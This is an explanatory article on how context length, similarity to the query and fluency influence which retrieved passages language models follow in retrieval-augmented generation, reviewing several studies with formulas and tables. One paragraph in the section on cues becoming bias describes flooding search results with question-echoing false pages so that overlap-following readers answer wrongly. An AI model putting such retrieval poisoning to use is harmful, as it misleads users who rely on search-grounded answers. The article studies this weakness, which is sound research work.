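# How length, similarity to the query and fluency affect which contexts language models use

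## What a context is and how length, similarity and fluency are measured

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can answer a question from what it learned in training or from text supplied with the question. Many products depend on supplied text because it lets a model answer from private files or from news published after its training ended. The text often contains more than one possible answer, and the model has to choose one. Since 2023, researchers have been testing whether surface cues influence that choice. These are features of a text's form that a program can measure without checking whether the text is true. The studies have focused on how long a text is, how closely it resembles the question and how fluently it reads.

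Length, similarity to the query and fluency don't make a statement correct, but they may accompany correctness often enough to be worth following. This makes the research harder to interpret, because the same behaviour can look like competence on one set of questions and a defect on another.

### Two passages about a bridge

Suppose a user asks, "Who designed the old stone bridge at Orwick?" (Orwick is an invented town.) A search program looks through a collection of documents and returns two passages.

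> Passage A: Anna Lind designed the old stone bridge at Orwick. She drew the plans in her first year at work.

> Passage B: Municipal records in Orwick attribute the crossing to Peter Holm, an engineer whose surviving letters describe the foundations, the masonry arches and a lengthy dispute about payment.

The query is the user's question or, in fact-checking studies, a claim that the model has to judge as true or not. A search finds passages, each of which is a context, and a language model, called the reader, reads them and writes the answer. This process is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

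The reader may also have an answer before it sees either passage. Parametric knowledge is what a model learned in training and can produce without any context. It is named after the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If the reader answers "Peter Holm" when given the question without a passage, passage A contradicts its parametric knowledge. This is a context-memory conflict. Passages A and B also contradict each other, which is an inter-context conflict. *MillStone* (2025), a paper on how open-minded language models are, takes both terms from a 2024 survey by Xu and colleagues. The survey also lists intra-memory conflict, where a model's learned answers disagree depending on how the prompt is worded.

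In both kinds of conflict, either side can be right. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) points out that new information is a common cause of context-memory conflict, in which case the context is right and the memory is out of date. But a context can also be a rumour that contradicts a correct memory. Inter-context conflict is common in ordinary search results, at least for disputed claims. For *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) collected 1,329 claims from fact-checking sites and retrieved up to five pieces of evidence for each. For 451 of the claims, about a third, at least one piece supported the claim and at least one other refuted it.

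### What "preference" can mean

Papers in this area often report that models "prefer" some kind of context, and the word covers several different measurements.

Sometimes using a context means following it instead of memory. To test this, an experimenter checks that the model answers "Peter Holm" without any context, then supplies passage A alone and records whether the answer changes to "Anna Lind". Hagström and colleagues use a graded version of this test. Their ACU score rises as the evidence shifts the model's probabilities towards the verdict that the evidence supports. *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein, 2026) reports AUROC, which measures how well a feature such as length separates the contexts a model used from those it did not.

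An experimenter can also give the model two passages at once and see which passage's answer it gives, though its memory may still play a part. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) paired passages written by a language model with passages retrieved by a search, and used a score called DiffGR to measure how far the answers favoured the generated passages.

Context use can also be measured by accuracy. In *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG pipelines*, Ross (2026) held the retrieved documents fixed and varied only their form. Ross compared the originals with thirteen transformed versions (selections, summaries and reformulations), measuring how accurately four models answered from each. A model that does better with summaries "prefers" them only in a loose sense, since no other text was competing with the summary for the model's answer. It may also do better because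 the summary kept the sentence containing the answer while another version lost it. Ross therefore also measured answer retention, which is whether a document still supports the known answer after the transformation, and suggests that differences in retention may explain part of the gains that earlier work attributed to other mechanisms.

A reader can score high on one of these measurements and low on another. For example, it might give up its own answer for almost any passage it sees alone, including passage A, yet give passage B's answer whenever it sees both. An experimenter can measure both of these behaviors without knowing who designed the bridge, but measuring accuracy requires a known correct answer.

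### The measures

The simplest measure of similarity is the Jaccard index. Take the set of distinct words in the query and the set of distinct words in the context, after putting everything in lower case and removing punctuation. Divide the number of words in both sets by the number of words in either:

J = shared distinct words ÷ all distinct words

The Orwick query has 8 distinct words. Passage A has 17, including every query word except "who", so the two share 7 words and together contain 8 + 17 − 7 = 18. This gives J = 7/18, or 0.39. Passage B has 25 distinct words and shares only "the" and "Orwick" with the query, so J = 2/31, or 0.06. The index counts only exact word matches, so "crossing" does not match "bridge", and "attribute the crossing to" does not match "designed", though they mean roughly the same thing. It also gives "the" as much weight as "Orwick".

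Query-entity overlap avoids some of this because it counts only names. A program picks out the named entities in the query (people, places, organisations) and calculates the fraction that also appear in the context. The only entity in the Orwick query is the town, which both passages mention, so both score 1.0. Wangsajaya and colleagues leave out queries in which the program finds no entities, because the fraction's denominator would be zero.

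For fluency the studies use two quite different stand-ins. The older is the Flesch reading ease score, which Rudolf Flesch published in 1948 and which needs only counts of sentences, words and syllables:

Flesch = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

Higher scores mean easier text. Passage A has 19 words, 2 sentences and 22 syllables, which gives 206.835 − 9.64 − 97.96 = 99.2. Passage B has 27 words and 51 syllables in one sentence, which gives 206.835 − 27.41 − 159.80 = 19.6. Scores can fall outside the range of 0 to 100 that people often give for the scale. Wangsajaya and colleagues report an average of −165.69 for one collection of model responses. Text with few full stops can produce such a score, because a program may read 300 words as a single sentence and subtract more than 300 points for it.

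Perplexity, the newer stand-in, is calculated from the probability a language model assigns to each token (a word or a piece of one) given the tokens before it. The surprisal of a token is the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability, so a probability of 1/2 gives 1 bit, 1/4 gives 2 bits and 1/8 gives 3 bits. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprisal, and it is lower for more predictable text. For example, four tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8 have an average surprisal of 2 bits and a perplexity of 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options.

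A text's perplexity depends on the model used to compute it. Hagström and colleagues used two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B. On CounterFact, a dataset of short template sentences, many of them deliberately false, average perplexity was higher for Llama (172.94) than for Pythia (113.43). On ConflictQA, whose longer passages come partly from a language model, the average was lower for Llama (7.55) than for Pythia (9.29).

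Length is usually counted in characters. The table below gives the measures for the Orwick passages. It omits perplexity because no particular model has been run on the passages.

| Measure | Passage A | Passage B |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | 96 | 183 |
| Distinct words | 17 | 25 |
| Query words present (of 8) | 7 | 2 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| Query-entity overlap | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Words per sentence | 9.5 | 27 |
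| Syllables per word | 1.16 | 1.89 |
| Flesch reading ease | 99.2 | 19.6 |

### Why the measures move together

If a reader answers "Anna Lind", the table doesn't show whether that is because passage A is shorter, closer to the query or easier to read, since it is all three. The example exaggerates this problem, but part of it comes from how the measures are calculated.

If the query has q distinct words, the context has c, and they share s, the Jaccard index is J = s ÷ (q + c − s). The context can share at most q words with the query, so when c is at least q, J cannot exceed q ÷ c. For example, if a context of 40 distinct words contains all 8 distinct words of a query, J is 8/40, or 0.20. If a context of 160 distinct words contains all 8, J is 8/160, or 0.05. Contexts that score as similar by this measure therefore tend to be short.

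The averages reported by Hagström and colleagues show how large this effect is. CounterFact contexts are about 45 characters long and have a mean Jaccard similarity of 0.89 to their claims. ConflictQA contexts are about 570 characters long and have a mean similarity of 0.09, even though they contain, on average, 76% of the words in the claim. That percentage is a second measure of similarity, which divides the number of shared words by the number of words in the claim, and it can reverse a ranking. DRUID, the same researchers' collection of claims and web evidence, has a higher Jaccard similarity than ConflictQA (0.12 against 0.09) but a lower share of claim words present (66% against 76%). This is probably because DRUID's claims are about twice as long, which raises the ceiling q ÷ c on Jaccard similarity. The second measure also depends on length, but it gives long contexts an advantage,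 since a longer text has more chances to contain any given word.

These cues are hard to study separately because changing one also changes the others. For example, adding the harmless sentence "The town lies on a small river in the north." to passage A lengthens it from 96 to 141 characters. The addition also lowers the passage's Jaccard similarity from 0.39 to 0.28, even though all the matching words remain, and raises its Flesch score from 99.2 to 100.8. If the reader then switches to passage B, the experimenter cannot tell whether the change in length or in similarity caused the switch.

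Rewriting a text to make it more fluent can also change its length. *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues, 2025) used 162 newspaper paragraphs that language teachers had simplified by hand. Average surprisal fell from 5.01 to 4.77 bits per word, but the average paragraph also shrank from about 120 words to 97. Comparing the simplified versions with the originals therefore also means comparing shorter texts with longer ones.

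### When readability and perplexity disagree

Flesch scores and perplexity are both proxies for fluency, but they often rank texts differently. Shuffling the words inside each sentence of passage A leaves its Flesch score at exactly 99.2 but sharply raises its perplexity under any competent model. In their survey of earlier work, Thieffry and Martinc (2026, *Assessing Readability with LLMs*) note that readability formulas ignore the depth of a sentence's grammar and whether one sentence follows from another.

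*Interpreting Classical Readability Formulae as Surprisal* (Ehara, 2026) works out how far the classical formulas can count as measures of surprisal. They are related to surprisal because long words tend to be rare, and rare words are surprising. In running English text, however, the number of syllables in a word accounts for only about a third of the variation in its surprisal (R² = 0.34). The effect of each extra syllable also shrinks quickly. A one-syllable word averages 6.04 nats (the unit of surprisal with natural logarithms) and a two-syllable word 9.67, but a third syllable adds less than 1 nat and later ones mostly add even less. The Flesch formula, by contrast, lowers the score by the same amount for each extra syllable, however many the word already has.

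Across genres, the link nearly disappears. In the 500 documents of the Brown corpus, a standard collection of American English in fifteen genres, Ehara found a correlation of 0.10 between a document's syllables per word and its average surprisal. Technical prose uses many long words that are common in its own field. A pharmacology abstract may therefore be rated difficult by the Flesch formula but have ordinary surprisal under a language model trained on many such abstracts.

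Sentence length is the other reason perplexity and Flesch scores disagree. Perplexity is an average per token and has no separate term for sentence length, while Flesch subtracts about one point for every extra word per sentence. Ehara compares 189 news articles at three levels of difficulty. From the advanced to the elementary versions, the mean Flesch score rises from 53.1 to 64.5, and nearly half of that gain comes from shorter sentences (5.3 fewer words each, at 1.015 points a word). The mean surprisal per word falls by less than 3%, from 7.55 to 7.34 nats. These surprisal figures use only word frequencies, whereas a language model also uses the preceding words, so they can suggest where the two measures will differ but not by how much for a given reader.

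Flesch reading ease and perplexity can rate the same text in opposite ways. Among the three datasets that Hagström and colleagues describe, CounterFact has the easiest contexts by Flesch (61.65, against 56.25 for ConflictQA and 53.54 for DRUID) but the highest perplexity (172.94 under Llama, against 7.55 and 16.08). One of its sentences has the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton working for the BBC. The sentence is easy to read, but a language model trained on many texts linking Hinton with Google assigns its last word a very low probability. The standard deviation of CounterFact's perplexity is about three times the mean, so a minority of extreme sentences probably pulls the average up, and very short texts give a model little to predict from. Even so, perplexity is an awkward measure of fluency because it rises when the content is unexpected as well as when the wording is clumsy, and a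 context that contradicts a model's parametric knowledge is almost by definition unexpected. A model that neglects high-perplexity contexts may therefore be reacting either to bad prose or to a conflict with its parametric knowledge.

Simplified language does not reliably lower perplexity either. Thieffry and Martinc cite earlier research showing that texts with a deliberately restricted vocabulary can have higher perplexity than advanced academic prose, because the simplified texts differ from most of the text that models train on.

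A good Flesch score does not guarantee that people find a text easy to read. Gruteke Klein and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 638 adults reading the original or simplified version of each newspaper paragraph. They then checked which scores predicted the change between versions in how long readers looked at words, how many words they skipped and how often they turned back. Readability formulas, including Flesch, predicted these changes poorly, and average surprisal tended to predict them best. When a paper reports that models favour "easy-to-understand" contexts, it is worth checking which score it used, because the phrase is best read as shorthand for that score.

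### When a cue becomes a bias

Following word overlap can be reasonable when a reader has no better information. Suppose there are 100 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect passage, and in 80 of them the correct passage shares more words with the query. A reader that always follows the higher overlap gets 80 answers right without assessing the content, whereas picking at random would get about 50.

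The same reader predictably gets the other 20 questions wrong, because overlap points to the wrong passage. A second reader weighs what the passages contain and is right 85% of the time, whichever passage has the higher overlap. The two readers have similar totals, 80 and 85 out of 100, but they differ much more when the questions are split by whether overlap points to the correct passage. On the 80 questions where it does, the overlap reader gets all 80 right and the content reader gets 68. On the other 20, the overlap reader gets none right and the content reader gets 17.

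Real readers presumably fall between these extremes, and the same split can estimate where. Let r be the share of questions on which a reader follows overlap, and a its accuracy on the rest. When overlap points to the correct passage, the reader is right with probability r + (1 − r)a. When overlap points to the wrong one, that probability is (1 − r)a. The difference is r. With r = 0.4 and a = 0.85, accuracy is 91% on the first group and 51% on the second, and the 40-point gap equals r. The overall accuracy of 83% would not show this reliance on overlap. The estimate assumes that questions in the two groups are equally hard to settle by content, which a real test would have to arrange.

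The failures on those 20 questions count as bias because the reader follows the cue even though the passages contain enough information to decide against it. Wangsajaya and colleagues call this kind of reliance a shortcut. A correlation between overlap and context use does not establish bias on its own, because a reader that judged relevance perfectly would also use high-overlap passages more often wherever those passages tended to be the relevant ones. Hagström and colleagues similarly caution that their own correlations do not show causation.

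A cue's usefulness also depends on who writes the documents. Suppose someone fills the search results with pages that repeat likely questions word for word and give false answers, until overlap points to the correct passage for only 30 of the 100 questions. The overlap reader then answers 30 questions correctly, down from 80. The content reader still answers 85 correctly if the new false pages are no harder to recognize as false than the old ones.

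## 2023 to early 2024: conflicting passages built to see which one wins

Real search results rarely consist of just two passages that give different answers to the same question, so researchers who wanted to see which answer a language model would use made the conflicting passages themselves. The way they made them affected what they found.

### Building ConflictQA

Before 2023 the usual method was entity substitution. A program took a passage that supported the original answer and replaced that answer with another name of the same type. Longpre and colleagues tested language models this way in 2021 and found that the models tended to keep the answers they had learned in training.

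In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) suspected that the edited passages were simply unconvincing. In one of their examples, a passage edited to make London the capital of the United States still lists the Washington Monument among the city's landmarks. Given this passage, ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C.", as many people would.

Xie and colleagues' dataset, which later papers call ConflictQA, uses false passages that a language model wrote from scratch. The questions came from PopQA, which has about 14,000 questions about named entities, and StrategyQA, which has 2,290 true-or-false questions that take several steps of reasoning. The model under test first answered each question without context and wrote a short passage explaining its answer. Xie and colleagues treated this passage as a written form of the model's parametric knowledge. They then picked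 a rival answer (another entity of the same type for PopQA, the opposite verdict for StrategyQA) and had ChatGPT write a passage supporting it.

For the question "What is the capital of Kingdom of France?", ChatGPT's own passage described Paris as a centrally located city with a long history as a royal capital. The rival passage named Néma as the capital and the site of the royal palace, and cited the French government's official website.

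Two checks removed weak pairs. A second model, trained to judge whether one text supports another, rejected any pair in which either passage did not support its answer. Its judgments were correct in 99% of the 200 cases the researchers checked by hand. The researchers also gave each model its own passage back and asked the question again. ChatGPT changed its answer on 4.7% of the PopQA questions and GPT-4 on 3.9%, which suggests that the models had made up some of these "memories" when first asked. After both checks, about 7,900 PopQA questions remained for ChatGPT and 9,500 for GPT-4.

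In the test, the reader chose between the memory answer, the rival answer and "uncertain". The memorization ratio is the number of memory answers divided by the total number of memory and rival answers, so a reader that always gives the memory answer scores 1.

### A coherent falsehood against memory

When an entity-substituted passage was the only context, reader models mostly kept their own answers, as in the 2021 work. On the same questions, they mostly changed their answers when ChatGPT had written the false passage. Xie and colleagues also examined 50 cases in which the reader had kept its answer despite a generated passage. In 34 of them, the passage was ambiguous, common sense settled the matter, or the question itself strongly suggested the answer, so readers rarely kept their answers without such a reason.

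They attribute the difference to coherence, but the two kinds of passage also differ in other ways. The edited passage about London still contains evidence for Washington, so a careful reader would be right to discount it. The generated passages contain little such evidence. They are also unusually direct, because ChatGPT wrote each PopQA passage to support a claim built from a template, such as "X is the capital of Y". The query about France has a Jaccard similarity of 0.75 with the sentence "Néma is the capital of the Kingdom of France", but only 0.26 with the opening sentence of the Paris passage. One pair doesn't establish a pattern across the dataset, but the experiment did not vary word overlap separately from coherence, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

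### Supporting and opposing evidence together

Xie and colleagues next supplied both passages at once. On PopQA, with the order randomized, ChatGPT gave the memory answer 42.7% of the time and the rival answer 56.7%. On StrategyQA, it gave the two answers almost equally often, 33.2% and 33.1%, and chose "uncertain" for the rest.

The paper describes the models' behaviour when they saw both passages as strong confirmation bias, because they gave the memory answer much more often than when they saw the rival passage alone. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, since adding a passage that supports an answer should make any model give that answer more often. An impartial model would have a memorization ratio near 50%, and ChatGPT's ratio on PopQA was 43%, which slightly favours the rival answer. The evidence of bias is stronger for GPT-4, whose ratio reached 80% on questions about the most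 popular entities, measured by Wikipedia page views. GPT-4 also showed a noticeable tendency to keep its memory answer when two passages opposed it and only one supported it.

A further test on PopQA gives better evidence of an imbalance in ChatGPT: its rival answers depended much more on supporting text than its memory answers did. The researchers replaced one passage with its bare answer and left the other intact. Doing this to the rival passage cut the share of rival answers from 56.7% to 18.8%. Doing it to the memory passage barely changed the share of memory answers, which went from 42.7% to 43.9%.

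This is a poor test of length, because cutting a passage down to its answer also removes the reasons. The researchers also sorted intact pairs by relative length and found that ChatGPT favoured the longer passage. The effect was clearest on StrategyQA, where a longer passage usually contains more steps of reasoning, so content again varied with length.

Moving the rival passage from second place to first also raised its share, from 52.9% to 59.7% on PopQA and from 25.0% to 41.0% on StrategyQA. When the researchers split the StrategyQA evidence that ChatGPT had been following into separate facts, ChatGPT switched to the intact opposing passage in 38.2% of cases.

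### One retrieved passage and one generated passage

Language models wrote both sides of the basic ConflictQA pair, so it cannot show how reader models treat model-written text next to human text. *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, by Tan and colleagues, made that comparison. Some systems give the reader model both a search result and a background passage that a model has written for the question. Tan and colleagues had noticed that these systems sometimes answered correctly from the search result alone but incorrectly when the generated passage was added.

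The researchers used 12,367 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, and 20,150 from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. For each question, a search program called Contriever supplied its top-ranked Wikipedia passage, which was 100 words long plus a title. A language model wrote the other passage after seeing only the question. Without a length instruction, models wrote more than 250 words, so the prompt specified a length. For models that followed this instruction poorly, the researchers tried several target lengths and kept the one that brought the generated passages closest in length to the retrieved ones. The average difference in length was less than 3%. On Natural Questions, the retrieved passages averaged 107.3 words and GPT-4's averaged 108.0.

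The reader then answered each question twice, once from each passage alone. Tan and colleagues kept a question only if each answer appeared word for word in its own passage and exactly one of the two answers was correct. The first condition makes it more likely that the reader took its answer from the passage. The second splits the questions into a generated-correct set, where only the generated passage led to the right answer, and a retrieved-correct set, where only the retrieved passage did. With GPT-4 as both writer and reader, the generated-correct set had 1,120 questions from Natural Questions and the retrieved-correct set had 763.

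Finally, the reader saw both passages in random order and answered again. It had already answered every question in the retrieved-correct set correctly from the retrieved passage alone, so the difficulty of that passage cannot explain a failure on that set.

To measure which passage the reader followed, the researchers compared its final answer with the two earlier ones:

DiffGR = (share matching the generated passage's answer − share matching the retrieved passage's answer) ÷ (sum of the two shares)

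DiffGR runs from −1, when the reader always follows the retrieved passage, to 1, when it always follows the generated one. On GPT-4's retrieved-correct set from Natural Questions, 73.79% of the final answers matched the generated passage, 17.43% matched the retrieved one and the rest matched neither. DiffGR is therefore (0.7379 − 0.1743) ÷ (0.7379 + 0.1743), or 0.62. A perfect reader would always follow the retrieved passage on this set and score −1. GPT-4 followed the wrong passage in 81% of the cases where it followed either.

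The other readers behaved similarly. All are 2023 models, and in each row of the table the same model both wrote and read the generated passages.

| Reader (Natural Questions) | Accuracy when the generated passage was right | Accuracy when the retrieved passage was right | DiffGR when the retrieved passage was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91.34% | 17.69% | 0.62 |
| GPT-3.5 | 91.85% | 14.94% | 0.66 |
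| Llama 2 13B | 90.22% | 18.64% | 0.60 |
| Llama 2 7B | 70.77% | 21.51% | 0.50 |

If the two sets are equally hard, the 74-point gap between GPT-4's accuracies on them estimates how often it followed the generated passage regardless of what either passage contained. GPT-4 gained little from comparing the passages. It was right on about 61.5% of the 1,883 questions in the two sets combined, compared with 59.5% for a rule of always following the generated passage.

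Those totals also show that GPT-4's own passages were right more often than the retrieved ones on the questions where the two conflicted, so favouring them may have been reasonable. But readers also favoured generated passages when those were right less often. When GPT-3.5 read passages by the weaker Llama 2 7B, the generated passage was right for 701 questions and the retrieved one for 1,502. On the questions where the retrieved passage was right and GPT-3.5's own memory agreed with neither passage, it still favoured the generated one, with a DiffGR of 0.60.

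### Memory, order and the quality of the search

A model may favour a passage it has written because the passage repeats what the model has already memorised. To test this, Tan and colleagues asked each question without any context and kept only the cases in which the memory answer, the generated passage's answer and the retrieved passage's answer were all different. For GPT-3.5, this left 457 questions in the retrieved-correct set from Natural Questions. DiffGR was 0.68 on these, against 0.66 before filtering, and the reader gave its memory answer in less than 1% of cases. GPT-4's score fell from 0.62 to 0.56.

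The filter uses only one memory answer per question. A model's parameters can encode several answers, and its generated passages come from those same parameters, so a passage could still agree with the model's memory in a way the filter misses. Passages by other models help check for this. On the same kind of filtered set, GPT-3.5 had a DiffGR of 0.63 with passages by Llama 2 13B, so self-agreement cannot explain most of its preference for generated passages. It may explain more for Llama 2 13B, which scored 0.58 on its own passages and 0.40 on GPT-3.5's.

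The order of the passages made a small difference. On questions from Natural Questions, GPT-3.5 had a DiffGR of 0.70 when the generated passage came first and 0.67 when it came second. On TriviaQA, the scores were 0.68 and 0.56.

Better retrieval did not help much either. For Llama 2 7B, DiffGR was 0.50 with passages from Contriever, 0.51 with passages from BM25 (a standard keyword-matching method) and 0.47 with passages that human annotators had marked as containing the answer.

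### Similarity to the question

The generated passages resembled the questions more closely than the retrieved ones did, even where the generated ones were wrong. Tan and colleagues measured this with Jaccard similarity, which is based on word overlap, and BERTScore, which compares words through a language model's numerical representations of them and so gives some credit for synonyms. They scored each sentence of a passage against the question and kept the highest score, so that irrelevant sentences didn't dilute the result. The scores are therefore not comparable with Jaccard figures for whole passages. In the retrieved-correct set from TriviaQA, the average Jaccard similarity was 0.37 for generated passages and 0.18 for retrieved ones. The BERTScore averages were 0.90 and 0.86.

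One TriviaQA question asks which city was the capital of Pakistan between 1959 and 1967, while Islamabad was under construction. The correct answer is Rawalpindi. GPT-3.5's generated passage begins by repeating the dates and the phrase "the capital of Pakistan", but gives Karachi as the answer. The retrieved passage describes a move, "first shifted temporarily to Rawalpindi in the early 60s", and then a later one to Islamabad. The generated passage has a word-overlap score of 0.47, and the retrieved passage has 0.16. GPT-3.5 answered "Karachi".

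To see whether such differences predicted the reader's choice, the researchers calculated a similarity gap for every question:

Δsim = (generated similarity − retrieved similarity) ÷ (generated similarity + retrieved similarity)

For the Pakistan question this is 0.31 ÷ 0.63, or 0.49. They ranked the questions by the gap and split them into five equal groups. DiffGR was generally higher in groups with larger gaps. Since the retrieved passage was right in every group, a model guided by content alone would have scored −1 in all of them.

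This is still a correlation across different questions. In the Pakistan example, the retrieved passage overlaps less with the question, but it is also harder to use, because the model has to infer what moved and whether "the early 60s" covers the period in the question. Tan and colleagues noticed the same pattern in other examples, where high-similarity passages often stated their answers outright, while low-similarity ones required the model to recognize synonyms and make inferences. A model that preferred whichever answer was easier to extract would produce the same rising trend even if similarity itself had no effect.

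An experiment could separate the two by changing only a passage's similarity to the question. The researchers tried this, but found it difficult to make a model write a passage that answered a question while staying dissimilar to it. Some of the overlap is a by-product of answering the question. For example, a direct answer to "What is the capital of France?" almost has to contain the words "capital" and "France".

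### Complete and truncated passages

Tan and colleagues had more success with a second difference between the passages, their completeness. Search systems commonly cut articles into fixed-length blocks, so a retrieved passage may start or stop in the middle of a thought. One TriviaQA question asks what the Allies of the First World War called the German defence line known as the Siegfried Line. The retrieved passage contains the correct name, "Hindenburg Line", but it covers two different defensive lines and breaks off in mid-sentence. The generated passage is complete, but it opens with a full sentence that gives the wrong name, "Westwall", and then dates the construction to between 1936 and 1940, well after the First World War.

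To test completeness, the researchers prepared three versions of each generated passage:

- a complete passage, which the model wrote to the required length
- a sentence-cut passage, made by letting the model write at length and stopping at the end of a sentence near the limit
- a word-cut passage, made in the same way but stopping at the limit, even in mid-sentence

Each version competed with the same retrieved passage. The researchers kept only questions for which the three versions had BERTScores within 0.05 of each other. The versions also had nearly equal average lengths, which were 105.7, 105.8 and 107.1 words for GPT-3.5 on Natural Questions. The table gives DiffGR on the retrieved-correct questions.

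| Reader and questions | Complete | Sentence-cut | Word-cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Llama 2 13B, Natural Questions | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Llama 2 13B, TriviaQA | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

Ending on a whole sentence made little difference, but having a complete passage made a large difference in three of the four rows. For GPT-3.5 on Natural Questions, the fall from 0.75 to 0.49 means that the generated passage won about 74% of the contests that had a winner, down from 88%. The exception, GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, is based on only 181 questions.

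This is stronger evidence than the similarity slices because the researchers changed the passages themselves. The similarity filter's tolerance of 0.05 is wider than the 0.04 gap between the average generated and retrieved passages on TriviaQA, but a threshold of 0.005 led to the same conclusions. The average BERTScores also matched closely for GPT-3.5, at 0.873 for both the complete and the sentence-cut versions on Natural Questions.

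It is unclear which aspect of completeness mattered. A model asked for 100 words writes a different passage from one asked for no particular length, and it often includes a conclusion. The conclusion may repeat the answer, whereas the cut versions lose whatever came later in the text, so repetition could account for part of the effect. Incompleteness also leaves much of the original preference unexplained. With word-cut passages, both the generated and the retrieved text were fragments of about the same length, and GPT-3.5 still followed the generated one about three times as often on Natural Questions.

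### A reply from fact-centric RAG

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, reported something close to the opposite. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B showed no general preference for model-written passages when answering questions from them. The final version (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which adds "Fact-Centric" to the title, limits the claim to questions of fact. Ross, comparing the two lines of work, calls the results within RAG mixed. Much of the disagreement is probably due to the teams' different definitions of a model-written passage.

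| | *Blinded by Generated Contexts* | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the model-written passage | Written from the question alone | Paraphrase of a human-written passage |
| Content of the two passages | Different | The same, apart from the answer |
| Source of a wrong answer | The writer's or reader's own mistake | A false answer swapped in on purpose |
| Readers | GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 7B and 13B | GPT-3.5, Llama 2 70B |

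Chen and colleagues took 1,000 human-written passages from each of Natural Questions and MS MARCO, a second collection of real queries, and had both models paraphrase them. They made true and false versions of every passage by inserting either the correct answer or a plausible wrong one. They could then pair a true human passage with a false one written by the reader, or the reverse.

On Natural Questions, GPT-3.5 followed the true passage 70.3% of the time when a human had written it and 70.9% when GPT-3.5 had. Llama 2 70B did so 81.4% and 81.0% of the time. On MS MARCO, changing who wrote the true passage also changed each model's score by less than one point. By contrast, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the conflicting questions that Tan and colleagues drew from Natural Questions differed by 77 points depending on which passage was right.

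The paraphrases differed in style from the originals. Under GPT-2, an older and smaller language model, the human passages from Natural Questions had an average perplexity of 36.1, against 24.7 for GPT-3.5's paraphrases and 19.4 for Llama's (lower means more predictable). So the reader models did not favor text merely because it was more predictable, at least when the facts on both sides were otherwise equal.

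Paraphrasing a passage changes little else that might make a model prefer it. The paraphrase has roughly the same sentences in the same order, so there is no particular reason to expect it to resemble the question more than the original does. It is also no more complete. Every human passage in the Natural Questions sample was exactly 100 words long, which suggests that the text was cut to a fixed length, and paraphrasing doesn't restore what was cut. The design therefore largely removes differences in similarity to the question and in completeness, which Tan and colleagues had identified as likely causes of the preference.

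Another experiment by Chen and colleagues supports this reading for one of their two models. They had the models write new passages from a question and its correct answer, and paired these with passages that also contained the correct answer. GPT-3.5 chose the new passage 86% of the time on Natural Questions and 75% on MS MARCO. Llama 2 70B did not show the same preference, at 38% and 57%. Each figure comes from a random selection of only 100 passages. Because both passages gave the same answer, the researchers had to ask the model which one it had used, and its report may be wrong. With the same method, passages of more than 300 words had no significant advantage over passages of normal length.

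The wording of the task also mattered. When Chen and colleagues asked the models to rate a passage's quality from 1 to 5, both scored model-written passages higher than human-written ones. When they asked how suitable the passage was for answering the question, GPT-3.5's preference shrank and was no longer statistically significant, but Llama 2 70B still rated model-written passages higher on both collections.

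Chen and colleagues conclude that language models prioritize factual accuracy over authorship. Part of their evidence is that models favoured true passages even on questions they had no prior knowledge of, meaning questions they got wrong all five times when asked without context. On such questions from Natural Questions, GPT-3.5 followed the true passage 58.6% of the time and Llama 2 70B did so 75.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers suggest that the models recognize patterns typical of factual text.

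A simpler explanation is that some of the apparent preference for facts may be a preference for coherence. The false passages were made by entity substitution, which puts a wrong answer into text written around the right one. One such passage places the Washington Monument in London. Even without any information about the question, a model can detect that a name does not fit the dates and places around it. A preference for coherence may not help against a false passage that a model has written from scratch, like the one that gives Néma as the capital of France.

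## From 2024: what makes a document convincing to a model

Most of the passages in the earlier experiments concerned simple facts, and a language model had usually written or edited at least one passage in each pair. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) used web pages about disputed questions to see which features of a text correlate with a model's choice. These pages differ in evidence and tone as well as in their answers, and sometimes neither side is simply wrong. The researchers concluded that models rely heavily on a page's relevance to the question and largely ignore features that matter to people, such as scientific references and a neutral tone.

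### Real web pages with opposite answers

Their dataset, ConflictingQA (unrelated to Xie and colleagues' ConflictQA), consists of yes-or-no questions such as "Are electric cars really green?" GPT-4 wrote the questions from a list of 191 subjects. GPT-3.5 turned each question into an affirmative and a negative statement, and the researchers took the top 20 Google results for each.

A search for one answer often returns pages that support the other. The researchers therefore had two models judge each page's stance and kept only the pages on which the models agreed. From each page, they took the 512-token passage that the retrieval model TAS-B scored as closest to the question. Finally, they gave each passage to the model being tested alongside the text "This website has no text", and dropped the passage if the model misjudged its stance. For Llama 2 Chat, this left 238 questions and 2,208 passages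 averaging 365 words.

In the main test, the reader saw one passage for yes and one for no, without web addresses or dates, and had to answer from those two texts alone. The researchers repeated this for every opposing pair, in both orders, and calculated a win rate for each passage p:

WR(p) = comparisons in which the reader gave p's answer ÷ all comparisons involving p

For example, a passage with six opponents takes part in 12 comparisons. If the model gives the passage's answer in nine of them, the passage's win rate is 75%. The researchers used only passages with at least five opponents.

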